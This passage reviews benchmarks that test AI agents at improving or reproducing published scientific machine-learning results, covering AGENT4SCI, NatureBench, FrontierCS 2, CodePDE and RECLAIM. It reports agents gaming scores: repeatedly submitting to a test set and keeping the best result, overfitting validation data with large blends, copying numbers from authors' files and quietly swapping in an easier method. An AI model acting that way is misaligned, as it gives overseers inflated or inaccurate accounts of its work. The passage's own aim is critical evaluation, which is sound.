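Zhong and colleagues ran Opus three more times on six benchmarks, without the extra instructions. They also ran a restricted version with the same model, time and hardware, in which Opus could use standard search software to tune the existing settings but could not change the network's design or training objective.

| Benchmark | Improvement in each of four full runs | Mean | Tuning only |
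|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (changing astronomical objects) | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.9%, −0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (activity of DNA regions) | 6.1%, 5.8%, 6.4%, 6.2% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.4%, 7.7%, 7.1%, 7.8% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.9%, 12.4%, 10.7%, 11.3% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench | 46.4%, 45.1%, 47.6%, 44.3% | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta | 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5%, 29.4% | 47.9% | 4.6% |

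Tuning alone gave nearly half of the full gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, but only about a tenth on CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta. This is probably because the last three papers had already searched for good settings, while DART-Eval and TIDMAD used fixed settings for their baselines. So the agents did more than tune settings that the papers had left untuned. But the comparison doesn't separate engineering from science, because restricting the agents to tuning also ruled out engineering changes such as replacing a Mars detector.

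The four full runs gave similar results on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, PFDelta, two runs gained about 65% and the other two about 30%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to whether Opus found the better training objective, and suggest that gains from insight vary more than gains from engineering. That may be right, but the evidence is a single benchmark, because PFDelta is the only one of the six where they classify the gain as insight.

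The variation is large enough to change the ranking. If the main results had used the PFDelta run that gained 29.4%, Opus's average over the 20 benchmarks would have been 8.7%, below Sonnet's 9.6%. Zhong and colleagues sensibly decline to treat the averages as a leaderboard.

When the goal is discovery, it is reasonable to give more weight to the best run, provided that the cost includes the failed attempts and somebody confirms the resulting model on fresh data. A better model is useful however many attempts it took to find.

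### Three weaknesses and the instructions written to fix them

The agents used their 12 hours differently. Opus was active throughout, reading the results of each round before planning the next. GPT-5.4 was active for about one hour. It wrote a long script that ran over a hundred experiments, and waited without checking any results while it ran. Gemini alternated between the two approaches. Zhong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4's approach helps explain its low average, although the agents differ in many other ways.

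They found three weaknesses that kept recurring:

- Agents misjudged novelty. Claude repeatedly described a cosine learning-rate schedule, which is standard practice, as a creative breakthrough.
- They wasted hardware. Processors often sat idle because agents ran experiments one after another that could have run together.
- They stopped exploring. Once a change helped, the agent often spent the rest of the run tuning around it.

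Zhong and colleagues wrote a skill, or set of instructions, for each weakness. The skill for finding ideas tells the agent to play a "crazy research scientist" who despises tuning. It has the agent review the literature on the scientific field and machine learning, then put its bolder ideas ahead of its safer ones. The skill for managing experiments covers monitoring jobs and keeping every processor busy, and bans spending the first round on the baseline. The last skill interrupts the agent every hour with a checklist, which includes whether an expert in the field would find its current work interesting.

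With all three skills, Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 4.4% to 8.1%. Opus did better than before on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. Without PFDelta and Mars-Bench, its average still rose from 5.4% to 13.8%.

For GPT-5.4, the skills helped on 12 benchmarks and hurt on eight. Nearly half of its overall gain came from Mars-Bench. On PFDelta, where the skills had helped Opus a lot, GPT-5.4 went from a gain of 4.6% without the skills to a loss of 12.8% with them.

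The skills worked best on CarbonGlobe. In its default run, Opus combined the predictions of 14 versions of the published model, which together took about 49 GPU-hours to train. The published model predicts the 40 years in order, using each year's prediction as an input for the next, so early mistakes carry forward. When Opus had the skills, it replaced this model with a network that predicts all the years in a single pass. Eight of these networks together took less than six GPU-hours to train and made predictions about 500 times as fast as the published model. The error fell to 0.391, an improvement of 35.3%.

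Opus also improved results on Mars-Bench, GEO-Bench-2 (satellite images) and TreeFinder (dead trees in aerial photographs), but it used larger or multiple networks that took more than ten times as long as the baseline to make predictions.

The gain could be less than a doubling on new benchmarks, because Zhong and colleagues wrote the skills after studying how agents failed on these ones. The skills contain no task-specific advice, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The main results also use only one run per benchmark. The three skills were tested together, so their separate effects are unknown. The instruction to look for the latest pretrained models might explain much of the gain on some benchmarks.

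### Engineering, insight and the missing human comparison

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gains in the default runs came almost entirely from engineering rather than research-level insight. Their evidence supports this for most of the benchmarks, but the distinction is not always clear. They list additional training objectives among the agents' familiar tricks, yet elsewhere they describe one that Opus added in its default run on PFDelta as a non-obvious reformulation based on domain insight.

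A better test might be whether the change depends on a fact about the scientific problem, and whether that fact would help with other models. The power balance objective passes, because it follows from the physics of any grid and would work with other models. The change to the Mars detector fails, because nothing about Mars explains why it worked. The single-pass forecast on CarbonGlobe is in between, because it is a standard machine learning design but suits a problem in which errors can build up over 40 years. None of these three ideas was new, but a lot of good applied research consists of noticing that a known idea fits a problem.

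It is harder to judge how difficult the improvements were, because no human researchers attempted the same tasks. Zhong and colleagues say they couldn't get the right experts for long enough. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether an expert would struggle to match a 10% gain or could have achieved it in a day if anyone had tried.

The second explanation is plausible for many of the benchmarks. Sixteen of the 20 come from conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where authors mainly want to introduce the data and often run standard models for reference. Purohit and colleagues trained models on 20 datasets, so they can't have given the Martian cones much individual attention.

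Gains were mostly smaller where people had worked harder on the model itself. The baseline for ProteinGym was the top method on its public leaderboard, and the best agent improved it by 1.1%. The baselines for ATAT and gRNAde, which designs RNA molecules, are models that their papers were written to introduce, and the best gains were 1.5% and 2.6%. UniSite, which finds places on proteins where drugs could bind, is an exception, with a gain of 11.8%.

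A useful comparison would give specialists working with and without an agent the same baseline, 96 GPU-hours and sealed test set. IEEE BigData's *AI Emulation Challenge*, an open competition on the CarbonGlobe data with a hidden test set, may provide a similar comparison for one benchmark if entrants report how much of the work their agents did.

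## Other tests that ask agents to beat published work

In AGENT4SCI, the agents started from a working copy of the published model. Other benchmarks also compare agents with the published result but withhold the method, so the agent has to develop its own method to reach a competitive score.

### Scientific problems without the published method

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built the 90 tasks in *NatureBench* from papers in six Nature-family journals, mainly *Nature Machine Intelligence* and *Nature Methods*. They started with about 5,500 papers from 2022 to 2025 and kept only those where machine learning was central, the data were public and a program could score the result. The tasks cover six areas, including protein biology, molecular design and physical modelling.

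The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, with nothing that would identify the paper or its method. It has four hours and no web search, and it gets one GPU on nearly every task. The score is relative improvement, calculated as in AGENT4SCI except that the baseline is the number printed in the paper, not a rerun. An agent "matches" the published result if it does at least as well, and "surpasses" it if it does more than 10% better.

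Wang and colleagues tested twelve agents in June 2026. These five matched the most results:

| Model | Matched, all tasks | Surpassed, all tasks | Matched, physical modelling | Surpassed, physical modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | 17.8% | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.4% | 14.4% | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.1% | 15.6% | 3 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 15.6% | 4 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
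| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 12.2% | 4 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

Opus 4.7 cost about $22 per task, and its median result was only 0.7% worse than the published one. Several stronger models have come out since, so these figures are out of date.

The agents mostly succeeded by using familiar methods. Wang and colleagues classified 900 runs by ten of the agents, and 32.2% of the runs matched the published result. In 45.5% of those successes, the agent turned the problem into ordinary supervised prediction, in which a model learns to map inputs to known answers. Another 37.2% came from tuning, general engineering, or larger and pretrained models. Only 8.3% came from alternatives based on reasoning about the science, and 9.0% came from methods close to the paper's own. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in AGENT4SCI.

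One of Opus 4.7's successes was on a task to identify cancer genes. The data consist of eight gene networks, with measurements for each gene and labels for some. The published method, TREE, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, adapted to graphs. Opus instead trained an older kind of graph neural network that combines information from neighbouring genes. Its first submission scored 1.7% below the published result. It then tried different depths and settings, retrained on the validation labels as well as the training labels, and averaged many models. By the sixth submission it was 17.7% ahead. As Wang and colleagues point out, though, Opus didn't propose a new way of finding cancer genes.

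The success rates are probably a little too high, because an agent can submit predictions for the test set as often as it likes, sees the exact score each time and keeps its best one. Some of the gain from such a search comes from fitting the test set. On a task about predicting the function of DNA sequences, GPT-5.5 submitted 258 times, including many sweeps of its decision thresholds, and attempt 220 scored highest. It still finished 14% below the published model, which was pretrained on a large collection of DNA.

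### Beating computer scientists' own code

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026), from a team based largely at UC Berkeley, has a stricter test. It contains 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. For 47 of them, the team took the code released with a paper, deleted the part that implements the paper's main contribution and left the rest in place. The agent has five hours to write a replacement, without internet access. The other task is an original code-breaking challenge.

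The agent can submit a version at any time for a score on a set of development workloads. The evaluators then run the version it names as final on a suite that includes workloads the agent has never seen. The agent passes only if this version beats the deleted code on every measure and every workload. Each measure has its own threshold. For example, on a task about generating video faster, the new code may take at most 96% of the deleted code's time and must keep image quality within narrow limits.

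Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). None of the other 11 agents passed half, and all 12 failed the same 16 tasks. Each agent tried each task once. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top models cost roughly $17 to $40 per attempt. It also reports that the leaderboard had grown to 20 models by early December, with Opus 5.5 still first and two Gemini 4 models tied at 26 passes. One of those, Gemini 4 Argon, had passed fewer than half the tasks in the benchmark paper, so the leaderboard presumably includes newer runs.

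Under the all-or-nothing rule, most runs whose overall score beat the authors' code still failed because they missed at least one threshold. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra was faster than the original on every clip and on average more faithful to the full, slow computation, but it failed because two clips fell outside the limits on image quality. Opus 4.7's cancer-gene model would also have failed under this rule, since it was slightly worse than the published method on one of the eight networks.

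Neither passing a task nor scoring well on it shows whether an agent had a good idea. One task concerns private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which one. In the published scheme, every reply includes an extra value for each group of entries. The user needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal their previous lookup. Muse Wonder 1.0, a Meta model, replaced the values with two checksums, from which the user can work out the one they need. According to Faisal, this made lookups 27% smaller. No other passing agent reduced them nearly as much, yet GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher. Mang and colleagues found Muse Wonder's idea only by reading the code.

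Skill at speeding up numerical code carries over to scientific machine learning, because simulations and neural solvers depend on such code. The 58% result probably doesn't carry over, because in many of these tasks a program can quickly check whether an answer is exactly right, whereas a scientific model has to be trained first and its error can vary with the seed. The agent also starts with a repository in which everything but one component works. The 58% isn't comparable with NatureBench's 17.8%, because it came from newer models and a pass could require a much smaller gain than 10%.

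The test's design would transfer well to scientific machine learning. A test could delete the method from a paper's repository, rerun the original to set the score to beat, and require the agent's replacement to beat it on every physical system in a hidden test set. Unlike NatureBench, it would not rely on published scores or give agents feedback from the test set.

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sakana AI system that runs research projects with coding agents. In one project, the system developed an evolution strategy, an algorithm that searches for good settings by trying random variations and favouring the ones that work. The new algorithm matched or exceeded CMA-ES, a standard evolution strategy, on five of seven simulated control tasks that were not used to develop it, and did worse on the other two.

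### New solvers for differential equations

McGreivy and Hakim's critique raises the question of whether a solver designed by an agent beats a good conventional method or only other neural networks. *CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, May 2025) included conventional methods in its comparison. In this system, a language model writes a conventional solver in Python from a description of the equation. If the program crashes, the model is given the error message and has up to four rounds to fix it. Once the program runs, the model is given the solver's numerical error and can try to reduce it. The repair rounds raised the share of solvers that ran, averaged over 16 models, from 41% to 84%.

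The five test problems were advection (something carried along by a flow), Burgers' equation, a reaction–diffusion equation, the compressible Navier–Stokes equations for gas flow, and Darcy flow through a porous material. Li and colleagues compared the generated solvers with solvers written by hand, with two software packages, Dedalus and PyPDE, and with published neural networks. These are the relative errors of the conventional methods:

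| Equation | Written by hand | Dedalus | PyPDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advection | 0.103% | 0.620% | 0.203% |
| Burgers | 0.0355% | 0.278% | 0.0592% |
| Reaction–diffusion | 0.229% | 5.20% | 22.1% |
| Compressible Navier–Stokes | 1.89% | 2.01% | 25.2% |
| Darcy flow | 0.480% | – | – |

The generated solvers beat the handwritten ones on four of the five problems. On Burgers' equation, Gemini 2.0 Flash's solver had an error of 0.0106%, 70% lower than the handwritten solver's. The exception was reaction–diffusion, where the handwritten solver handles the reaction and the diffusion in separate steps. The table shows that the two packages' errors on this problem are about 23 and 97 times the handwritten solver's, so a comparison with the packages alone could easily have missed CodePDE's one loss.

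A generated solver with a lower error than the handwritten one may fit the comparison data better without being closer to the true solution. For advection, the handwritten "solver" is the exact solution, yet its error is 0.103%, because either the comparison data contain small numerical errors or interpolation between grid points adds some. Li and colleagues recorded running times, but their headline comparison covers only accuracy.

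Still, these are stronger baselines than most neural solvers have been compared against. The neural networks generally did worse than the best generated solvers. For these five problems at least, asking an agent for a conventional solver looks like a better choice than asking it for a neural one, unless someone needs so many solutions that training a network is worth the compute.

Later systems have changed how the model plans the solver. *PDE-SHARP* (2025) has the model do a mathematical analysis before writing code. *AutoPDE* (2026) has the agent first choose a strategy, such as how to divide up space and keep the calculation stable, and revise it when the numerical results are poor. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) is a common test across several software libraries that grades accuracy and efficiency together, which is closer to the comparison missing from CodePDE's headline result.

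Papers on systems that design neural solvers have compared them with weaker baselines or made a different kind of claim. *AgenticSciML* (2025), whose corresponding author, George Karniadakis, co-invented physics-informed networks, uses ten specialised agents that propose, criticise and refine designs and can consult a store of known methods. The tasks include inverse problems and learning solutions that must satisfy a differential equation. The main claim is that the agents produced new models and training procedures, which appear neither in the store nor in standard formulations. Their novelty is hard to establish, because a language model may have learned a method that the store leaves out.

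In *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, Loo and Braga-Neto (2026) had "virtual labs" of agents assemble neural operators from five kinds of building block, including Fourier layers and transformers. The agents chose to mix different kinds in 99.8% of their logged decisions. When Loo and Braga-Neto replaced the language models with fixed rules, some searches settled on a single kind. No design was best on every problem, which suggests that a search like this may have to be repeated for each new one. Choosing from five known kinds of block is also a much narrower task than inventing a method.

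The broadest test of this sort is *AutoPDEBench* (Li, Wang and Sun, September 2026), which uses 25 datasets that standard networks handle badly, such as supersonic flows, supernova blast waves and forecasts over 5,000 steps. In each round, the agents write the network, the training objective and the settings, then see only the validation error. The resulting solvers clearly outperformed five general-purpose neural networks.

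That comparison favours the agents, because they could redesign the whole model for each dataset, while the general-purpose networks had only their settings tuned. In some datasets, for example, the equation's coefficients vary from one simulation to the next, and a network that doesn't receive them can't predict reliably. Specialised networks exist for some of these difficulties, including NeuralCFL for high-speed flow. Beating the five general-purpose networks doesn't show that an agent can beat NeuralCFL or a conventional solver. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), an August survey, describes the autonomous search for new deep-learning methods as still at an early stage, which seems right.

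### Why beating a score can be easier than recovering a method

An agent that only has to beat a score can use any method, so it can choose one that trains quickly, has reliable software and suits its hardware. An agent reproducing a paper has to follow the paper's method, including any parts that are slow, fragile or poorly described.

In NatureBench, two agents did worse when told to reproduce a paper's method than when they chose their own. To check their tasks, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to reproduce the methods faithfully. They counted a run as successful if its score was no more than 5% below the published one. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 30 of the 90 tasks with the paper and on 41 when it had no paper and chose its own method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 21 with the paper and 29 without.

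Agents did worse when they knew more about the solution, mainly because the published methods needed heavier training and more complicated software. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got no result on 29 tasks when told to follow the paper, compared with one task when it was free to choose its method. With more time, the gap might shrink or reverse. The success criterion depends only on the score, so the 30 successes may not all be faithful reproductions.

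The acceptance rule is also often looser, because an agent can beat a score by any margin, while a reproduced number usually can't be too high or too low. This is why two of Hans and Bilionis's Burgers runs could be more accurate than the original paper and still fail to reproduce its published error.

An agent can also concentrate on the one measure that is scored, while the original researchers may have had several aims. Wang and colleagues think this explains some of the largest gains on NatureBench. *FrontierCS 2* gives a clear example, from a task to design a circuit that decides which data packet a network switch sends next. Opus 5.5 made the circuit faster by moving its counters out of memory and into registers, which are quicker to reach but take up more of the chip. Its circuit got the highest score, but it was also the largest of those that passed, and it can't handle as many priority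 levels as the published design was meant to.

Beating a published score isn't always easier than reproducing it, though. When a paper's code runs, an agent can often reproduce the result just by executing it, as CORE-Bench shows. And if the published method is strong, an agent without the recipe may not come up with anything good enough to replace it, as happened with GPT-5.5 on the DNA sequences. On NatureBench, runs that happened to use the same broad family of methods as the paper matched its result 37.7% of the time, compared with 29.6% for other runs. The published approach often seems to be a good one, even when an agent lacks the resources to follow it exactly.

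A higher score also does not test the original paper's claims. The TREE paper presents its method as an interpretable way to identify cancer genes, meaning that researchers can examine why it picks out a particular gene. Opus 4.7 beat TREE's score with an average of many graph networks, without running TREE or checking any of its explanations.

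## How compute, time and missing materials limit the attempts

An agent can fail to reproduce a paper because it runs out of compute or time, because the authors didn't release something it needs, or because it makes a mistake. A failed run rarely shows which of these caused it. The best evidence comes from the few tests that change one condition and hold the others fixed.

### Agents left most of their compute unused

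In the RECLAIM benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues gave the four agents a total of 10,208 H100-hours, and the agents used 1,888 (18.5%). Runs that didn't reproduce the target used 29% of their compute budget on average, so most stopped with much of it unused.

Some of this surplus was deliberate. Salunkhe and colleagues estimated that the 100 experiments needed about 1,154 H100-hours in total. An agent that ran each experiment once, without a mistake, would have used only 45% of its 2,552 hours. It is more informative to compare what the agents spent with what the experiments needed:

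| Budget per paper | Papers | Average estimated need | Average spent per run | Average grade (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100-hours | 59 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.80 |
| 32 H100-hours | 29 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 3.55 |
| 96 H100-hours | 12 | 53.9 | 6.0 | 2.54 |

On the papers with the shortest experiments, the agents ran for about twice the estimated time, which allows for some debugging and false starts. On those with the longest, they ran for six hours on experiments estimated to take 54. If the estimates are right, at most eight of these 48 runs were long enough to include the whole experiment, and only one run reproduced its target. The agents had usually given up or made a mistake long before the budget ran out.

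Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers expensive to reproduce are also more complex, because they more often require a full training run. That is plausible, but all 12 papers in the most expensive group were missing either the weights (four papers) or the code (eight). Their low grades could therefore be due to the missing materials instead, and 12 papers are too few to tell which.

Most of these attempts were cheap. At $2 per H100-hour, the 396 runs that started cost $4,835 in total, or $12.21 each, and GPU time made up 78% of the total. The average cost per successful reproduction was $66. MiniMax-M2.7 had the cheapest runs, at $6.17 each, but it cost $61 per reproduction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $13.66 per run and $50 per reproduction.

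### Where compute does matter

Compute rarely stopped these agents on these papers, as their unspent budgets show. It could still limit them on other papers, because the benchmark designers left out those for which compute would matter most.

In RECLAIM, the target is the experiment that needs the least compute to support the paper's main claim, and it can't require more than an estimated 96 H100-hours. Of the 200 papers in the pool for human auditing, 17 initially had estimates above that. AGENT4SCI's limit is much stricter, since the published model has to train within six hours on a single H200. Of the 207 scientific papers that Zhong and colleagues screened, 43% met this condition, the lowest pass rate among their seven criteria. Neither benchmark tests how an agent would handle a model that takes weeks to train on a cluster.

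Running a paper's original code under the agent's budget is the cleanest way to test whether that budget is too small, because it removes the agent's mistakes. ReproBAIT (Muthupandiyan et al.) did this with its 12-hour limit, which was far too short for RFdiffusion3 but only slightly too short for ProteinMPNN.

Better hardware can also change the result. The published baseline for DART-Eval, a benchmark on DNA regions, is a 494-million-parameter model adapted with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Zhong and colleagues had a GPU with enough memory to train all the weights, and doing so raised the score from 0.515 to 0.544. This 5.6% gain is almost as large as the 6.1% that Claude Opus 4.6 then added in 12 hours of research.

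A successful run may also need far more than the estimate. One RECLAIM target, which involved training a small language model, was estimated to need one H100-hour. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced it but used 6.2 of its 8 hours, partly because it trained a second model for comparison. A budget of twice the estimate would have ended the run before it finished.

Agents also waste some of the compute they are given. RECLAIM counts all the time an agent holds a GPU, even when the agent is only deciding what to do next. AGENT4SCI's agents often left processors idle, so the budget of 96 GPU-hours is an upper bound on the compute they used for the research.

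### What three days bought

NatureBench gives every task four hours, however demanding the published method is. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, its designers attributed 24.4% of failed runs to insufficient budget or time. Time played a much smaller role in RECLAIM, where the budget depends on the experiment. But NatureBench's label identifies what ended a run, and the agent might still have failed with more time, as extra time barely helped o1 on PaperBench.

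Zhong and colleagues tested longer runs by giving Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three days on each of two tasks, with the added skills and no human help. The first was a harder version of PFDelta, the electricity grid benchmark, using a grid with 2,000 buses. A conventional solver is too slow to use at scale on a grid this size, and slow answers lowered the score.

Opus reduced the power balance loss by 88%, from 1.180 to 0.139. It tried a range of networks and training objectives in the first 12 hours, then spent the remaining 60 hours mostly adjusting learning rates.

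GPT-5.4 reduced the loss by 99.5%, from 1.157 to 0.006. The improvement came from using the network's prediction as the starting point for a Newton–Raphson solver on the GPU, an idea it found only after about 24 hours of work on training objectives and network designs. Its program measures how badly each prediction violates the power equations and applies up to four correction steps, while the standard solver allows 50. With a 12-hour limit, the run would probably have ended before GPT-5.4 found this idea.

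The extra accuracy makes GPT-5.4's solution slower than Opus's. When the grids are processed in batches, it takes about 54 milliseconds per case, compared with 3.3 for Opus's. When cases are processed one at a time, the difference is small (about 85 milliseconds against 68).

The second task was CarbonGlobe, the forest forecasting benchmark. Here the longer runs did worse than the 12-hour runs with the same skills:

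| Agent | Improvement on test data after 12 hours | Improvement on test data after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | −25% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the results don't show that extra time is harmful. Opus happened to find its single-pass forecast in the 12-hour run, but did not find it in the three-day run and kept the original design. Finding a good idea evidently mattered more than having 72 hours instead of 12.

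GPT-5.4's result shows that the risk of overfitting to the validation data grows with time. After nearly 40 hours without progress, it trained 80 to 100 models and blended their predictions in about 277 stages, choosing from 1,449 candidates. At each stage it kept whatever lowered the error on the validation data. Some candidates lower that error by chance, and with so many choices these chance reductions add up. The validation error fell by 37%, from 0.604 to 0.379, while the test error rose to 0.753.

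Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap between the validation and test scores to overfitting by the blend. But their results table labels the validation score as the blend's and the test score as a single model's. If those labels are right, the scores come from different models, and overfitting may explain only part of the gap.

### How the chance of failure multiplies

The effect of missing code is easier to isolate, because a benchmark designer can delete part of a working program and leave the rest in place. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) did this with the AutoExperiment benchmark in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They took the code of four machine learning papers that other researchers had already replicated and picked 85 functions that the experiments depend on. The functions average 26 lines each.

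The agent gets the command that runs the experiment, the paper without its numerical results, and the code with one to five functions missing. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment and report the results. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code gives. Each attempt is limited to 50 actions, 30 minutes and $1 of model use.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the pass rates are out of date, but the way they fall is still instructive. The last column shows what would happen if an agent's chance of getting each function right were independent of the others:

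| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Two missing, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

Kim and colleagues describe the drop as precipitous, and by five functions most of the models almost never passed. But most of it is what simple multiplication predicts. If the chance of getting one function right is p, the chance of getting n right is

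pⁿ

With p = 0.365 and n = 5, this is 0.6%. The measured rates for two functions are a little lower than predicted, perhaps because the agent also has to pass more tests (8.7 on average instead of 6.1).

The same formula suggests why even much better agents would struggle with a full reimplementation. An agent that gets each function right 95% of the time would complete five functions 77% of the time, but 50 functions only 8% of the time. At 99%, it would complete all 50 about 61% of the time. These figures are rough, since a good agent tests each part and fixes mistakes before building on it, which raises p.

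The paper's text also mattered more when more code was missing. When only one function was missing, GPT-4o did fairly well without the paper, presumably because the surrounding code showed what the function had to do. Released code therefore helps even when it is incomplete.

Letting these agents take more steps raised the pass rate at first, but it levelled off at about 39%, so time wasn't their main limit. New attempts helped more. GPT-4o's pass rate with one function missing rose from 35.3% to 48.2% when it made five attempts and a perfect judge picked the best.

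### How 400 attempts ended

RECLAIM reports a broader but less controlled set of failures. A language model read the record of each run and chose which of nine labels, including success, best described how it ended. The weaker pair of agents in the table is MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.6-27B, and the stronger pair is DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2. Each pair made 200 attempts.

| How the run ended | Weaker pair | Stronger pair | All |
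|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the target | 23 | 49 | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the tolerance | 23 | 53 | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Ran a different experiment | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Used the wrong model, dataset or settings | 17 | 21 | 38 |
| Ended before producing a number | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| Couldn't get the software to work | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 6 | 7 | 13 |
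| Reported a number found in the authors' files | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| No label | 12 | 16 | 28 |

Of the 328 attempts not labelled "reproduced", 156 ended with an unchecked rebuild, a different experiment, the wrong materials or a copied number. More compute would not have helped these 156, because the agent was using its budget on the wrong thing. The 31 runs that ended before producing a number come closest to failing for lack of resources, but they did not necessarily run out of compute. A run also ended if the agent reached 300 rounds of tool use or filled its context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once.

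In one run, MiniMax-M2.7's target was 65.9% accuracy on a classification task. The agent first rebuilt the paper's baseline and got 54.2%, although the paper reports 61.4%. That gap was a clear sign of a problem with the data, the training or the evaluation. The agent noted the gap but carried on without checking the cause, and its final model reached 40.8%.

In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced the target method before writing any code, choosing a different one because it was easier to implement. No code had been released for either method.

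Stronger agents made fewer unchecked rebuilds and had far less trouble with software, but they used the wrong materials slightly more often. The authors are partly responsible for some of these mistakes, because on seven papers a setting in the released configuration file or model description differs from the one in the paper.

The largest group of failures is the 76 faithful runs that missed the tolerance, and this group also grew most among the stronger agents. Salunkhe and colleagues can't say how many of these misses were the agent's fault, because no human reproduced the results on the same machines. A different seed, different hardware or an unstated detail could each explain a miss.

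### Gaps in the paper or mistakes by the agent

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, using 48 papers from economics and political science. The papers mostly report regressions, which need little compute. Independent researchers had already reproduced all 48 from the original data and code, whereas not every RECLAIM target is known to be reproducible.

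A language model extracted a description of each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in the paper's tables. The agent filled in the tables from the description and the data, without seeing the paper, its results or its code. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, gave an effect the right sign (positive or negative) 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its estimates fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. These figures exclude the 19% of regression coefficients that it didn't produce.

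For tables that came out noticeably wrong, another agent compared the original program with the new one and looked for the cause of each difference. It could attribute a difference to the coding agent, the extracted description, the paper or missing data. It found a specific cause for more than three-quarters of the differences. The most common cause was a paper that described its own code inaccurately or incompletely, followed by mistakes by the coding agent. The strongest agents' own mistakes were a fairly small part of the total.

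These shares are hard to interpret because they depend on the agent as well as the paper. In one case, a dataset identified political parties by number, and the paper didn't say which number stood for the Democrats. Claude Code assumed 100 and got a poor result, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. The omission therefore counted as a cause of error only for Claude Code. A more capable agent reduces the number of errors attributed to the paper, even though the paper hasn't changed.

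GPT-5.4 also did the tracing, and it powered three of the seven agents under test, so it was partly judging its own work. A stronger test of whether a missing detail caused a failure would be to give the agent only that detail and check whether the result becomes correct.

Papers still seem to be a major obstacle to reproduction, and this is probably true in scientific machine learning too. A regression has a definite answer once the data and formula are fixed, which isn't true of a neural network. Machine learning papers often omit even basic facts about training. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the compute requirement directly from the paper for only 20 of their 100 targets.

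Kohler and colleagues suggest treating the code as the authoritative record of what the researchers did, and the paper as the explanation of why they did it. This is sensible for reproduction as long as the code is the version that produced the results.

### Data and software that somebody had to repair

In nearly all these tests, people first remove the papers with the worst problems. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that depended on paid models or whose data required payment, a sign-up form or a permission request. Kohler and colleagues skipped papers with no usable data.

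AGENT4SCI had the strictest selection, choosing 10 benchmarks from 497 papers in one conference track. Many papers were rejected for reasons unrelated to reproducibility, so the 98% rejection rate doesn't show how much of this work is impossible to reproduce. Zhong and colleagues first removed 290 papers that weren't about science. Automated screening against the seven criteria cut the remaining 207 to 70, and human checks cut these to 40. Of the last 30 papers rejected, 18 turned out not to be about science or had tasks that were too narrow. The reasons for rejecting the other 12 included reproducibility failures and missing training code.

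The benchmarks that survived still needed a lot of work. For three of the 20 in the full set, Zhong and colleagues had to write the training program themselves:

- UniSite, on protein binding sites, came with code for making predictions but not for training.
- GTPBD, on terraced fields, came with only the evaluation code.
- GEO-Bench-2, on satellite images, came with only the data.

Programming could not replace the missing GTPBD images. Google Earth's licence prevented the release of images for five countries, which left the test set 89.8% complete. The missing areas were the hardest ones, and Zhong and colleagues estimate that their absence raised the score by about ten points. An agent reproducing the paper from the public data would get a higher score than the published one and could easily mistake the difference for an improvement.

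People made these repairs with help from Claude, so the agents did not have to make them. AGENT4SCI's results therefore show what agents can do on tasks that have already been prepared for them.

RECLAIM's agents had to deal with software problems themselves. Five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight software failures on papers with complete releases occurred because there were no ready-made packages for RECLAIM's ARM processors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled the same missing packages better. It built the package from source for one paper. For another, it wrote a substitute but never tested it against the original, and the LLM judge disqualified the result.

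Software problems are harder for an agent to notice when they don't cause a crash. In a robotics task, two incompatible packages silently corrupted a dataset as the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, converted it. The agent trained on the corrupted data, didn't find the problem until round 233 of a possible 300, and spent the rest of its run working on it. A failure caused by missing or incompatible software can therefore look like one caused by a shortage of time.

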